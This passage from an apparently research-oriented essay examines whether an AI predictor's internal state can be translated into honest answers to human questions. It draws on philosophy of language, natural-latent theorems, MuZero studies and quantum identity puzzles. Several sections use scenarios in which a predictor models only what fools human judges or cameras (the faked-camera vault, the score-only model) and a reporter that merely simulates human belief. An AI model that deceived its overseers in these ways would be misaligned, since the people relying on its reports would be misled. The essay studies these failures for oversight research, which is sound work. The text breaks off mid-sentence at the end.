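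Davidson rejected both of the answers that defenders of alien schemes usually give, that a scheme organises the world and that it fits experience. To organise a cupboard is to arrange the things in it, so anyone who says that aliens organise the world differently has to say which things they arrange, and will use familiar concepts to do so. A theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme that fits experience would be a set of mostly true sentences that we can't translate. But an English speaker explains what makes "Der Schnee ist weiß" true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and this already translates it. Davidson took from the logician Alfred Tarski the idea that a good theory of truth for a language has to yield a statement like this for every sentence. He concluded that we can't understand truth in a language independently of translation,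 and so have no clear idea of a scheme that is true but untranslatable.

Davidson treated partial failure of translation differently. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl," the friend may have misjudged the boat, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Both are two-masted boats, and they differ in where the rear mast stands. To decide between the two interpretations, a listener has to assume that most of the friend's other beliefs are true and see which interpretation fits better. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought interpretation could not start without it. We can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement, and even then there may be no sharp line between having a different concept and having a different belief. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* summarises the result,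 nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

It is unclear how much of Davidson's argument applies to a predictor, since his speakers make assertions and a predictor produces images. If nothing in the predictor's state were translatable, his reasoning would give us grounds to deny that it had a conceptual scheme, but we would still have no answer about the diamond. The argument is also about whole languages, while a reporter can fail on a single question. A predictor's state might translate well for light, distance and movement but contain nothing that corresponds to whether this is the same diamond as yesterday.

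Suppose a reporter says "diamond" when there is a glass copy on the pedestal. The predictor may have been fooled, or the part of its state that the reporter reads may represent anything that looks like a diamond on camera. An interpreter who applies charity by making the predictor agree with people as often as possible will tend to choose the human simulator, which agrees with them even when they are wrong. Davidson's interpreter can do better by looking at everything else the predictor does. If it forecasts that a screen in front of the camera will rip, it is less plausible that it believes the real diamond is there. But this works only if the forecast reveals the deception.

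In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson with the example of people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine and can't understand Maxwell's equations or the general theory of relativity. If everyone were like that, a philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that no concepts were beyond their reach. Other minds could have concepts beyond our reach in the same way. Mantykoski (2006), in *Untranslatable Languages*, discusses a similar case from Timothy Williamson, in which superintelligent Martians speak a language that humans mostly cannot understand. Williamson concluded that if truth required translation into human languages, it would depend on what humans happen to be able to do. Mantykoski defends Davidson's claim that any language is translatable.

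I find nothing in these cases that blocks a reporter, since they are about concepts that people lack.

A physicist can tell a nine-year-old whether a toy is still in the box without explaining relativity. Similarly, a translator for ordinary questions would be threatened only if the predictor lacked the concepts those questions use.

In *Realismus und unübersetzbare Sprachen*, Gäb (2018) accepts part of each position, arguing that untranslatable languages are possible but that nobody could recognise one. This is plausible for human languages, because translation is the main evidence that a noise is speech. But a predictor's accurate forecasts show that it has information about what it forecasts, whether or not anyone can translate its state.

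In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Matti Eklund (2024) calls one language alien relative to another if its structure differs because it contains added elements, such as new kinds of expression and not just new words. *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the main argument that such languages are possible, which is that it would be a miracle if the languages familiar to us included every possible kind. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund considers AI systems as language users that may be very different from people.

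Eklund illustrates the idea with an explorer who returns from meeting aliens whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. The aliens learned when it was appropriate to utter each of our sentences, but they could not believe that reality contains objects, properties and relations, so they found it incredible that the sentences could be true. Eklund separates the question of whether this story is coherent from whether anyone could successfully theorise about a familiar kind of world in a language like theirs.

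If the story is coherent, it counts against Davidson's view but supports the possibility of a reporter. The aliens know when to say "The diamond is on the pedestal", which is all a person guarding a diamond needs from them. Even if an ontology without objects rules out a translation that preserves meaning, it may still allow a function from internal states to correct answers. Whether such a function exists depends on what the states distinguish, and a theorem can address that question.

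### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts also appear in another agent's model. Their agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be two photographs of a room. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity it does not observe directly. The two variables may have nothing obvious in common.

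A latent variable *M* mediates between the observations if they are independent once its value is known:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *M*) = P(*X*₁ | *M*) × P(*X*₂ | *M*)

If someone rolls a die with an unknown bias, the early rolls help predict the later ones only because they give information about the bias, so they don't help anyone who already knows it. A variable *R* is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A bicycle's colour is redundant in this sense if any small patch of a photograph of the frame shows it.

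The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. When the redundant variable has separate possible values, the proof is short. Suppose that *M* has the value *m*, and let *q* be the probability that *R* then has some value *r*. Since both observations reveal *R*, the events *f*₁(*X*₁) = *r* and *f*₂(*X*₂) = *r* always occur together, and each has probability *q*. They are also independent given *m*, so the probability that both occur is *q* × *q*. Therefore

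*q* = *q*²

and *q* is either 0 or 1. Exactly one value of *R* has probability 1, so anyone who knows *m* can work out *R*.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas nearly qualifies. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and the details of two distant chunks are almost independent once the temperature is known. By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that mediates between the same observations. If Bob's latent is also natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

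The converse also holds. Without further assumptions about Bob, Alice can be sure that her mediator is a function of any mediator he might use only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use *X*₁ itself, which is a mediator because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so her latent must also be a function of *X*₂. This makes it redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

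The theorem applies even to a predictor with no tidy latent variables. Let *X*₁ be what the predictor has seen and *X*₂ what it has to forecast. If it makes the best possible forecast from its state alone, then *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂ once the state is known, so the state is a mediator. Any feature of the world that someone could read from the past observations alone, and also from the future observations alone, must be a function of the state. An exact translator therefore exists for the bicycle's colour, whatever the predictor's ontology.

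Some questions about identity pass this test too. If a ball has a scratch that is visible in every picture, it can be identified both before and after a swap. The theorem gives no guarantee when two balls look the same in every picture, because neither the picture before the swap nor the one after shows which is which.

Wentworth and Lorell think this may also explain why concepts survive changes of theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and describes them with a natural latent, any new theory that fully explains how those parts are related must determine the old concept. This makes the comparison with physics more exact by specifying which concepts must survive. They also argue that shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have a good idea of what words might refer to. Separately trained neural networks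 also often develop similar internal representations.

Few real variables meet either condition exactly, so it is important that the theorem still works approximately. Let ε_red be the entropy that *R* still has after someone has seen either one of the observations, taking the worse of the two, and let ε_med measure how far the observations are from being independent given *M*. Then

H(*R* | *M*) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

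In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median unless the coin is nearly fair. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from 1,000 flips, so she is in real doubt about the first median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possibilities, and within it she is missing up to one bit of information about the first median. This suggests an average of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

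The theorem then implies that someone who knew the bias would be missing at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, about the median. Tracking the errors in the proof more carefully lowers the limit to 0.058 bits, and the true figure is roughly 0.04. So an agent that thinks in terms of biases can answer questions about medians nearly perfectly, but one that thinks in terms of medians can't do the reverse, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 will both almost always give a majority of heads.

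### Two cameras and a false picture

The diamond in the SmartVault looks like a good candidate for a natural latent, since every working camera shows whether it is there. Suppose that there are two cameras, and that three kinds of scene are possible:

| Scene | Chance | Camera 1 shows | Camera 2 shows | Diamond on the pedestal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 98% | diamond | diamond | yes |
| Theft in plain view | 1% | empty pedestal | empty pedestal | no |
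| Theft, with both cameras faked | 1% | diamond | diamond | no |

The variable that both cameras reveal is what the picture shows. The diamond's real location is not redundant, because the first and third scenes produce the same images. It also doesn't mediate between the cameras. Even when the diamond is known to be gone, one camera helps to predict the other, because both cameras show a diamond in half of those scenes and neither does in the other half.

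The content of the picture satisfies both conditions, so it is the natural latent here. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for the question that a human simulator answers, but not for the question about the diamond. In the proof of the converse, Bob uses one of the observations as his latent. In the vault, this corresponds to a predictor that models only the picture, which is enough to forecast one camera from the other perfectly.

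The approximate version of the theorem doesn't help much. Before looking, a person has about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. After seeing either image, 0.08 bits remain on average. Doubling this gives a limit of 0.16 bits, which is more than the person started with, so the limit rules nothing out. Even a small average error would not be very reassuring, because all of the error falls on scenes that show a diamond, and those include every theft that people would miss.

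More evidence can restore the guarantee. Suppose *X*₁ is the sequence of actions and *X*₂ is a longer video in which the fake screen always rips in the end. If the actions determine whether there will be a theft, and the later part of the video reveals it, then the theft is redundant between the two. A predictor that makes perfect forecasts from its state alone must then have a state that determines whether the theft happens. This turns Christiano and colleagues' informal point about the rip into a consequence of the theorem. But they were worried about a system that could fool every camera at once. If no later observation reveals the theft, it is not redundant between the actions and the video, so the guarantee does not apply.

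The theorem also assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observations. People and a capable predictor will often disagree about what the cameras will show, especially when a plan tampers with memory in a way that only the predictor understands. The theorem needs their predictions to match on only two observations, but this means the guarantee mostly covers familiar scenes, where people need a reporter least.

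### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that accounts for everything its observations have in common. Most scenes have more structure than that, because some facts affect the whole scene and others only part of it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with systems of many latents. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk that keeps its answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and when a visitor arrives with several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. A notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population growth, saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice.

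In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents and the amount of text is entropy. The total for any set of observations is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to them, counting only what each latent adds to the more general ones above it. This total can't be less than the joint entropy of the observations. If it equals that minimum for every set, the condensation is perfect. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) reports Eisenstat's theorem that any two perfect condensations of the same observations agree, in the sense that each latent in one, together with the latents above it, is a function of the corresponding group in the other. The paper also shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case.

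If a person and a predictor both condensed their observations perfectly, the person's concepts would translate, including those that concern only part of a scene. But a predictor can be good without condensing well. Gillen and Chiang consider 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, arranged in two groups. A model that generates the points one at a time, each from all the earlier ones, can capture the distribution perfectly, but it gets a bad condensation score on most sets of points. So does a model that turns one random vector into all 36 points at once. A model with separate variables for the groups and the clusters comes much closer to the minimum score. Many modern predictors work more like the first model, so the theorem does not cover them unless someone can reorganise their states.

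Perfect condensation also requires that each latent can be recovered from any single observation it contributes to. The diamond's real location fails this condition in the two-camera vault, as it failed redundancy. Demski notes that some distributions have no perfect condensation, even approximately, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

Eisenstat has looked for weaker conditions that still lead to agreement. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives the example of a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one at each step. One person might summarise the walk by its position at the halfway point, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another divides it at different times. Their variables don't match one to one, but a few of the second person's variables nearly determine each of the first person's. This would be enough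 for a translator, which can combine several variables in one answer.

It is less clear whether anything similar holds for camera images. In a picture of a tree, one latent might give the tree's position and others the shapes of its branches. The theory works best when large features can be estimated without samples from every small one, and a branch may be too large a part of the tree for that. Eisenstat sees reasons to think that the colours at different points in a visual scene will often not allow even the relaxed kind of condensation for which he can state clear agreement results.

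## The view that some predictors allow no translation

The theorems about agents and natural latents guarantee a translation only for facts that affect what a system has to forecast or achieve. Training doesn't reward a predictor for tracking anything else, and no translator can recover a fact that the predictor has dropped. Translation could also fail for a predictor that describes the world completely and correctly, because a human question might have no answer if the thing it is about doesn't exist.

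### What a predictor can afford to discard

If people adopted whichever Bayes net predicts best, that net might contain none of the variables they know. Christiano and colleagues add in a note that the net might instead keep a variable such as "diamond" but change its meaning, which could be even worse if nobody noticed. For example, the variable might now mean anything that looks like a diamond on camera. The forecasts would be just as good, but every convincing fake would fool the people who read the variable.

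Christiano and colleagues worry far more about "messy" mismatches than about exotic physics. In a messy mismatch, the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones, and people might not even recognise them as concepts. By contrast, they consider it unlikely that an AI would think of the world as vibrating strings, and expect the right translation to be fairly easy to pick out if it did. They can only sketch what a messy mismatch would look like. General habits of reasoning might be mixed up with particular beliefs, or a model might reason directly from a huge number of correlations that have no hierarchy of parts and wholes. Their evidence is that in 2021 people could recognise only part of the computation inside large language models. This shows that the rest was unexplained, which is much weaker than showing that it was untranslatable.

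A messy predictor could still cause problems for translation. Suppose it forecasts the vault's video by adding up 10,000 correlations between earlier and later patches of the image. Some hold because diamonds stay where people leave them, some because of the lighting, and some because the guards follow a routine. In ordinary scenes, they all fit a diamond on the pedestal, and a reporter can learn to report this. In a strange scene, half of them might fit a diamond and half a fake. The reporter could still weigh them and give an answer, but the predictor's own computation would not have determined whether the diamond was real.

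### Models that forecast only rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, provides clearer cases because some of its models are meant to discard information. The best-known is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being told the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its three networks. The first turns recent observations into an internal state. The second takes a state and a possible action, and returns the next state and the immediate reward. The third takes a state and returns a policy (the probability of each move) and a value (an estimate of future reward). MuZero plans by searching through these states, without having to produce a picture of the board or screen.

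To train it, the researchers run the model forward five steps from a recorded position and adjust all three networks so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match the results of actual play and search. Nothing else constrains the states, so they don't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct it. MuZero nevertheless played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, an earlier system that had been given the rules, and set a new record on the Atari games.

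The SmartVault's predictor is different because it forecasts video. But someone could build a vault the way DeepMind built MuZero, by training a model to forecast only the score that human judges will give a plan. A plan that protects the diamond and a plan that replaces it with a perfect fake would get the same score, so the model could represent both with the same state. No translator could determine from that state whether the diamond was there, even if the video contained a clue that the judges had missed.

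Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a model of this kind can get wrong. A model here consists of the rewards and the transition probabilities between a given list of states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, for each policy and each value function *v* in those sets, they agree in every state on the average of

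*r* + γ *v*(*s*′)

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Physical AI* (2026) gives an everyday example of what such a model might ignore: a logo may not matter for predicting whether a cup will spill, but may be essential for identifying a chemical. Suppose that pushing a cup has three possible outcomes:

| | Upright, logo visible | Upright, logo hidden | Spilled |
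|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance in the model | 10% | 80% | 10% |

If an upright cup is worth 1 and a spilled one is worth 0, both rows average 0.9. The model is value equivalent to the truth for this value function, though it is badly wrong about the logo. If we add a second value function that is 1 only when the logo is visible, its averages are 0.6 and 0.1, so the model is no longer value equivalent.

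Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As the policies and value functions become more varied, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a full model has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If the model has to be right for every action but for only 10 independent value functions, up to 1,000 of these probabilities remain free, and with 20 independent value functions, none do. So the argument from lost information is much weaker for a predictor that has to serve many purposes than for one built for a single game.

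The added purposes have to depend on the right facts, though. If people score every plan by its video, no new way of scoring videos will separate a diamond from a fake that looks the same in all of them. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, similarly argues that two histories can lead to the same forecasts of observations but differ in what is worth doing, unless the forecasts also reveal the reward. A vault owner's reward is having the diamond, but the forecasts show only its image.

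A model that is allowed to discard information may still keep it, and studies of trained models have had mixed results. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examines a model trained on a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The model placed states close together when the car could get quickly from one to the other, and far apart when it couldn't, even if they were neighbours in the ordinary description. This way of organising the task is unfamiliar, but it doesn't mean that the model lost the car's position.

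In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that tries to redraw the current observation from the model's internal state. The decoder drew the stones in Go accurately on positions like those from late in training. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, it often left out the ball, and in Ms. Pacman it blurred the moving characters. The Breakout state must still have contained the ball's position, because the agent chose its moves from the state alone and averaged about 359 points, which would be impossible if it couldn't tell where the ball was. The ball fills only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's error. The accurate drawings of Go stones are also unclear evidence of what the model would represent on its own, because training it with the decoder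 may have pushed it to keep details it would otherwise have dropped.

A better test fits a decoder to a finished model. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) does this for several models of a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. In the four models that worked, a linear function of the model's state explained about 90% of the variation in the physical state of the simulation. Their success rates at the task ranged from 49% to 93%, and even the least successful kept most of this information. A fifth model, trained without the term that stops states from becoming alike, succeeded 2% of the time, and a linear function could recover none of the information from its state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model that only has to predict its own next state can give every situation the same state and always predict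 correctly. But a world with only a block and a pusher gives a model little to discard, so the result for the four working models may not carry over to a building full of people.

MuZero's model was also unreliable at predicting rewards, which it was trained to do. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards the model predicted with the rewards that sequences of actions actually earned. The errors grew as the behaviour moved away from what the agent had done in training. A translator fitted to such a model could fail on the same unfamiliar behaviour, because the states it reads would no longer match what is happening in the game.

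Trainers can make a model keep more information. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that also training MuZero to reconstruct observations made its model more accurate without greatly changing how planning helped it. But this works only for things that the trainers can supply as targets. They can train a model to keep the video, but they have no record of where the diamond really is in the cases they're worried about.

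### Forecasting what people say

A predictor that learns from human speech seems much less able to do without human concepts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that forecasts society from principles about memes and never refers to individuals, but they concede that even this AI ought to make good predictions about what individual people say.

This concession is important. Suppose a predictor tracks only how many people in a town support a new bridge. If Ana starts to support it on the same day that Ben turns against it, the total doesn't change, so nobody could tell from it that Ana has changed her mind. Now suppose the predictor must also forecast what Ana will say when a neighbour asks her about the bridge. If exactly one of the two supports it and the predictor has only the total, it has to give each answer a probability of 50%, which adds a full bit to its prediction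 loss. That is strong pressure to keep track of Ana, compared with the 0.0005 bits at stake in the rare glint of a fake diamond.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mentions a more general version of this objection, that learning a human language may amount to learning the ontology that goes with it. Its author thinks this is partly right. The essay also argues that an AI that can already pick out dogs or tables reliably is unlikely to find a better way to do so as it improves. It is much more likely to replace the concepts of fundamental physics, as people have done several times while keeping roughly the ancient Greeks' concept of a dog.

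I think this objection largely succeeds as a claim about concepts.

A system that forecasts conversations about lost keys, stolen diamonds and moved furniture probably needs something that corresponds to "where" and "the same one". But it could forecast that an owner will call a diamond safe without tracking whether it is, because people talk about what they believe. It has to track a theft only if someone might find out and mention it. A predictor of both speech and video might use the concept "diamond" to forecast the owner's words but not to forecast what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues worry about this kind of split in language models. As the models become harder to understand, it may become unclear whether they use words to explain their own beliefs or only to predict what a person would say.

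### Which particle is which

So far the questions have had answers that a predictor might fail to keep. Physics suggests that some questions about identity have no answer to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) introduces the idea with two particles of the same kind and two boxes, which stand for two states that a particle can be in. If the particles are like ordinary balls, swapping them makes a new arrangement, so there are four arrangements. If they are bosons, the family of quantum particles that includes photons, swapping them changes nothing, so there are only three. When all the arrangements are equally likely, the chances are:

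| | Distinguishable particles | Identical bosons |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the left box | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Both in the right box | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One in each box | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Electrons belong to the other family, fermions, which can't share a state, so there is only one arrangement, with one in each box.

The predictor that counted balls A and B had lost information, because ball A was in one of the boxes. For identical bosons, though, the count is a complete description. A predictor that labeled them individually would predict one in each box in 450 of 900 trials, when the right number is about 300, making its forecasts worse by about 0.08 bits per trial. So training would push a predictor of such particles away from the ontology in which "Which one is A?" makes sense.

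The physicist Hermann Weyl wrote in 1931 that one cannot, even in principle, "demand an alibi of an electron". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view that the particles are individuals. On this view, if a group of particles starts in a state in which they are all alike, the laws keep it in such a state, which explains why there are fewer arrangements to count. There would be a fact about which particle is which, but no measurement could reveal it.

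A reporter fails on either view. If there is no such fact, the question has a false presupposition. If there is a hidden fact, no observation depends on it, so a predictor can't learn it. Many other questions about the particles still have answers, such as "How many are in the left box?", and when there is one in each box, people can still refer to "the one on the left".

The difficulty can arise even for the diamond in the vault, though only in a far-fetched case. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention a robbery in which someone swaps the diamond's atoms for new carbon atoms one by one over many years, which they call a non-central example of theft. If the new atoms are of the same isotope and in the same states as the old ones, the final arrangement is the same as if nothing had happened. Only the history differs, because atoms left the building and others came in. A predictor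 could represent that whole history, and people might still disagree about whether the owner has the same diamond.

### Which glider survived

A similar problem arises in the Game of Life, which has no quantum mechanics and whose whole state is visible. In the well-known kickback reaction, two gliders collide and a single glider comes out, travelling in the opposite direction to one of the originals. Someone tracking both gliders might ask which one survived.

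The cells don't determine whether the glider that leaves the collision is one of the two that entered it. Cells never move, so a glider doesn't keep the same cells as it travels, unlike a billiard ball, which keeps the same material. A glider remains the same glider because its pattern keeps reappearing further along the same diagonal, and the collision interrupts this sequence. If "same glider" requires an unbroken sequence, both gliders were destroyed and a third was created. If a glider can bounce, one of them turned round, as the name "kickback" suggests, and the other was destroyed. Each rule gives a well-defined function from the grid's history to an answer. The predictor can have the entire history and still give no reason to prefer one function to the other.

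So the problem here is the human concept rather than a lack of information. People formed that concept by watching gliders that didn't collide. Collisions don't always cause this problem. When a glider hits a pattern called an eater, the glider disappears and the eater soon returns to its original shape in its original place, so almost everyone would say the eater survived.

### Where a particle is

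"Where is it?" looks safer than "Is it the same one?", but it also runs into trouble in fundamental physics. Malament (1996), in *In Defense of Dogma*, defends the widely held view that relativity and quantum mechanics are compatible only in a theory of fields. On this view, statements about particles are really statements about how the fields behave. His argument is a theorem about what it would take for a particle to have a location. Suppose that for every region of space there is a yes-or-no measurement of whether the particle is inside. The theorem makes four assumptions:

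1. The laws are the same at all places and times.
2. The particle's energy has a lowest possible value.
3. No measurement can find the particle in two separate regions at the same moment.
4. Measurements don't affect each other's results if light has no time to travel between them.

It follows that the chance of finding the particle in any bounded region is zero, so there can't be any such particle.

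The proof starts with a region, A, and a copy of it, B, some distance away. By the third assumption, a particle in A isn't in B at the same moment. B then moves steadily, slower than light. For a short time, light can't pass between A as it is now and the moving B, so measurements in the two regions don't affect each other. The lower limit on energy makes quantum predictions change so smoothly that what happens over a short time fixes what happens later. The physicist Hans-Jürgen Borchers used this to prove a lemma, which implies that if A and B exclude each other at the start and don't affect each other for a short time, they exclude each other forever.

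But B can move to where A was, so a particle in A now can't be found there at that later time, or at any time close to it. The same lemma, applied backwards from that time, implies that a particle in A now can't be found in A now. The measurement for A must therefore always give the answer no.

Halvorson and Clifton (2001), in *No place for particles in relativistic quantum theories?*, close some loopholes in arguments of this kind. They also prove that particles with exact locations can't exist even as something that depends on more basic fields. Some philosophers respond by rejecting one of the assumptions. Others point to further evidence against taking particles as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Field Theory* mentions the Unruh effect, the prediction that an accelerating observer would detect particles where an unaccelerated observer finds empty space. The number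 of particles would then depend on the observer.

A predictor that used quantum fields would therefore have no exact answer to "Is the electron in the left box?" It could instead predict how likely a detector in the left box is to fire, which is a slightly different question. Halvorson and Clifton argue that field theory can explain such detections, and why it is useful to talk about particles. For an electron, the difference between the two questions becomes noticeable at distances of around 0.4 trillionths of a metre, a few hundred times smaller than an atom. That is far too small to matter when asking whether a diamond is on a pedestal.

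### Objects as patterns

Several philosophers deny that tables and diamonds have to be made of tiny objects that each have an identity and an exact place, which is the assumption that would make these results alarming. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe things more efficiently than by listing every detail. His main example was the Game of Life. If a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains only a glider, listing every cell takes a million bits, while giving the glider's position, phase and direction takes about 24. Forecasting the next 100 steps from the list takes 100 million cell updates, but someone who uses the pattern only has to shift each coordinate by 25.

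The philosopher of physics David Wallace applied this idea to quantum mechanics in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). On his account, a tiger is a pattern in the quantum state, and it is real because theories that mention tigers explain and predict things that would be hopeless to work out particle by particle. James Ladyman and Don Ross went further in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They deny that fundamental physics describes a collection of little things, and hold that objects exist at any scale where patterns support reliable predictions.

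This reply works well for most of what people ask. A diamond can be on the pedestal even if no electron has an exact location, because "diamond" refers to a pattern that is stable over distances and times much larger than those at which the trouble starts. It can also be the same diamond as yesterday, as long as an unbroken series of such patterns connects the two. The reply doesn't help when the pattern breaks down or when the question is about something smaller than the pattern:

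| Question | What the pattern settles |
|---|---|
| Is there a diamond on the pedestal? | The answer, except in contrived borderline cases |
| Is it the diamond that was there yesterday? | The answer, if nothing interrupted or gradually replaced the pattern |
| Which of the two gliders survived? | Nothing, until people choose a rule for collisions |
| Which of two identical bosons is A? | Nothing |
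| Exactly where is this electron? | Only the approximate region where detectors are likely to fire |

Christiano and colleagues describe a thought experiment that supports the reply. Aliens have been simulating our universe and hand us the program, together with the part that turns it into video. Its rules might be nothing like our physics, but we could run it, watch ourselves walking around, and gradually find out which parts of the computation correspond to familiar things. They think the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, though they want a general account of how people could recognise it.

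This argument supports the claim that the world contains diamonds, but it doesn't follow that a particular predictor's state represents them. The aliens' program computes every detail, so all the patterns are there, whereas a predictor with limited capacity can track only some of them. Dennett's reasoning suggests that it will track those that make its forecasts easier. For a predictor that handles physical objects, these will include most of the patterns people name, but if it only has to forecast the judges' scores, the useful pattern is whatever impresses the judges.

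### Machine concepts without human words

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, start instead with the model's distinctions. They ask whether a language model might represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. To find them, they propose looking for internal structures that recur reliably and affect the model's behaviour, without first deciding what the structures mean.

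Part of the case for this view rests on sizes of infinity. Assume that a network has infinitely many possible internal states. A property, in the broadest sense, is any set of these states, such as all those in which the network is about to refuse a request. People can describe a property only with a finite string of symbols. Such strings can be put in a list, so at most countably many properties have descriptions. But Cantor's theorem implies that an infinite set has uncountably many subsets, so some properties have no finite description.

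Real networks store numbers with limited precision and have finitely many states, so for them the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. A state made of 20 on-off values has 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. Any yes-or-no property of the state can be written as a table with one answer for each possibility, which takes about a million bits. Because there are so few short strings, fewer than one in a thousand of these properties has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table.

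The mathematics is right, but it isn't specific to neural networks. An ideal thermometer has infinitely many possible readings, so it too has uncountably many properties that nobody can describe, but that is no reason to think it has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary and that only those the model uses count as representations. But the argument can't show that any property the model uses lacks a finite description, because a real network's weights and code are a finite description of everything it computes. Some of these computations may still have no description short enough or familiar enough for people to understand. Pierucci and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and they give hypothetical examples, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late exception to a legal rule.

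Proponents of this view have a better argument, based on what they call a Fermi paradox. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside networks, but most of their methods start with a human concept and look for it, and they usually judge the other methods by whether people can label the results. So these findings don't show that networks contain only familiar concepts, which is a good reason to search differently.

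Even if a model had many xeno-representations, human questions could still have answers, because a translator can ignore distinctions that people don't ask about. Pierucci and colleagues exclude the reverse problem, human concepts that the model doesn't represent. They divide everything a model represents into what people can interpret and what they can't, so such concepts "fall outside this diagram". They take no position on whether any exist.

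Their discussion of groups of AI agents comes closer to the problem. If the agents share a reward and are penalised for sending messages, training favours messages that omit distinctions the recipients don't need. Experiments with simple agents have also shown that learning a shared code can change how each agent represents what it sees, giving more weight to the features the code describes. A distinction that matters to people but not to the agents' task could then disappear from both the messages and the agents' internal states. A human question that depends on that distinction would have no answer because the agents lack it, rather than because they have new distinctions of their own.

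## The view that a translator can exist and still be out of reach

If a predictor's state determines the answer to a human question, an exact translator exists, but it may take too long to run. A faster version may exist that nobody can find, or every version may be too long to write down. People who stress these obstacles can accept all the theorems about natural latents and still doubt that a reporter will ever work.

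### Answers hidden in a product of primes

A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse, and multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate. A contrived predictor could use it to record whether a diamond is in its vault. The predictor picks a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 if the diamond is there, or a remainder of 3 if it is gone. It then multiplies this prime by a larger random one and stores only the product. For example, 85 means the diamond is there, because 85 is 5 × 17 and 5 leaves a remainder of 1. 91 means it is gone, because 91 is 7 × 13 and 7 leaves a remainder of 3. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the product always determines the answer.

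With longer primes, the answer still exists but takes far more computation to find. RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number ending in 91, so it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. One of its two primes must therefore leave 1 and the other 3. The only known way to learn which is smaller is to factor the number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, which were found with Anthropic's model Claude in September 2026. The smaller one ends in 19 and leaves a remainder of 3, so under this code the diamond is gone. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), which implies that about 1,100 GPUs were running at once. A computer can multiply the two primes in less than a millionth of a second, so factoring the number took roughly 10¹⁵ times as much computing time as multiplying the primes.

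The cost of factoring a number *N* with the best known general method is roughly proportional to

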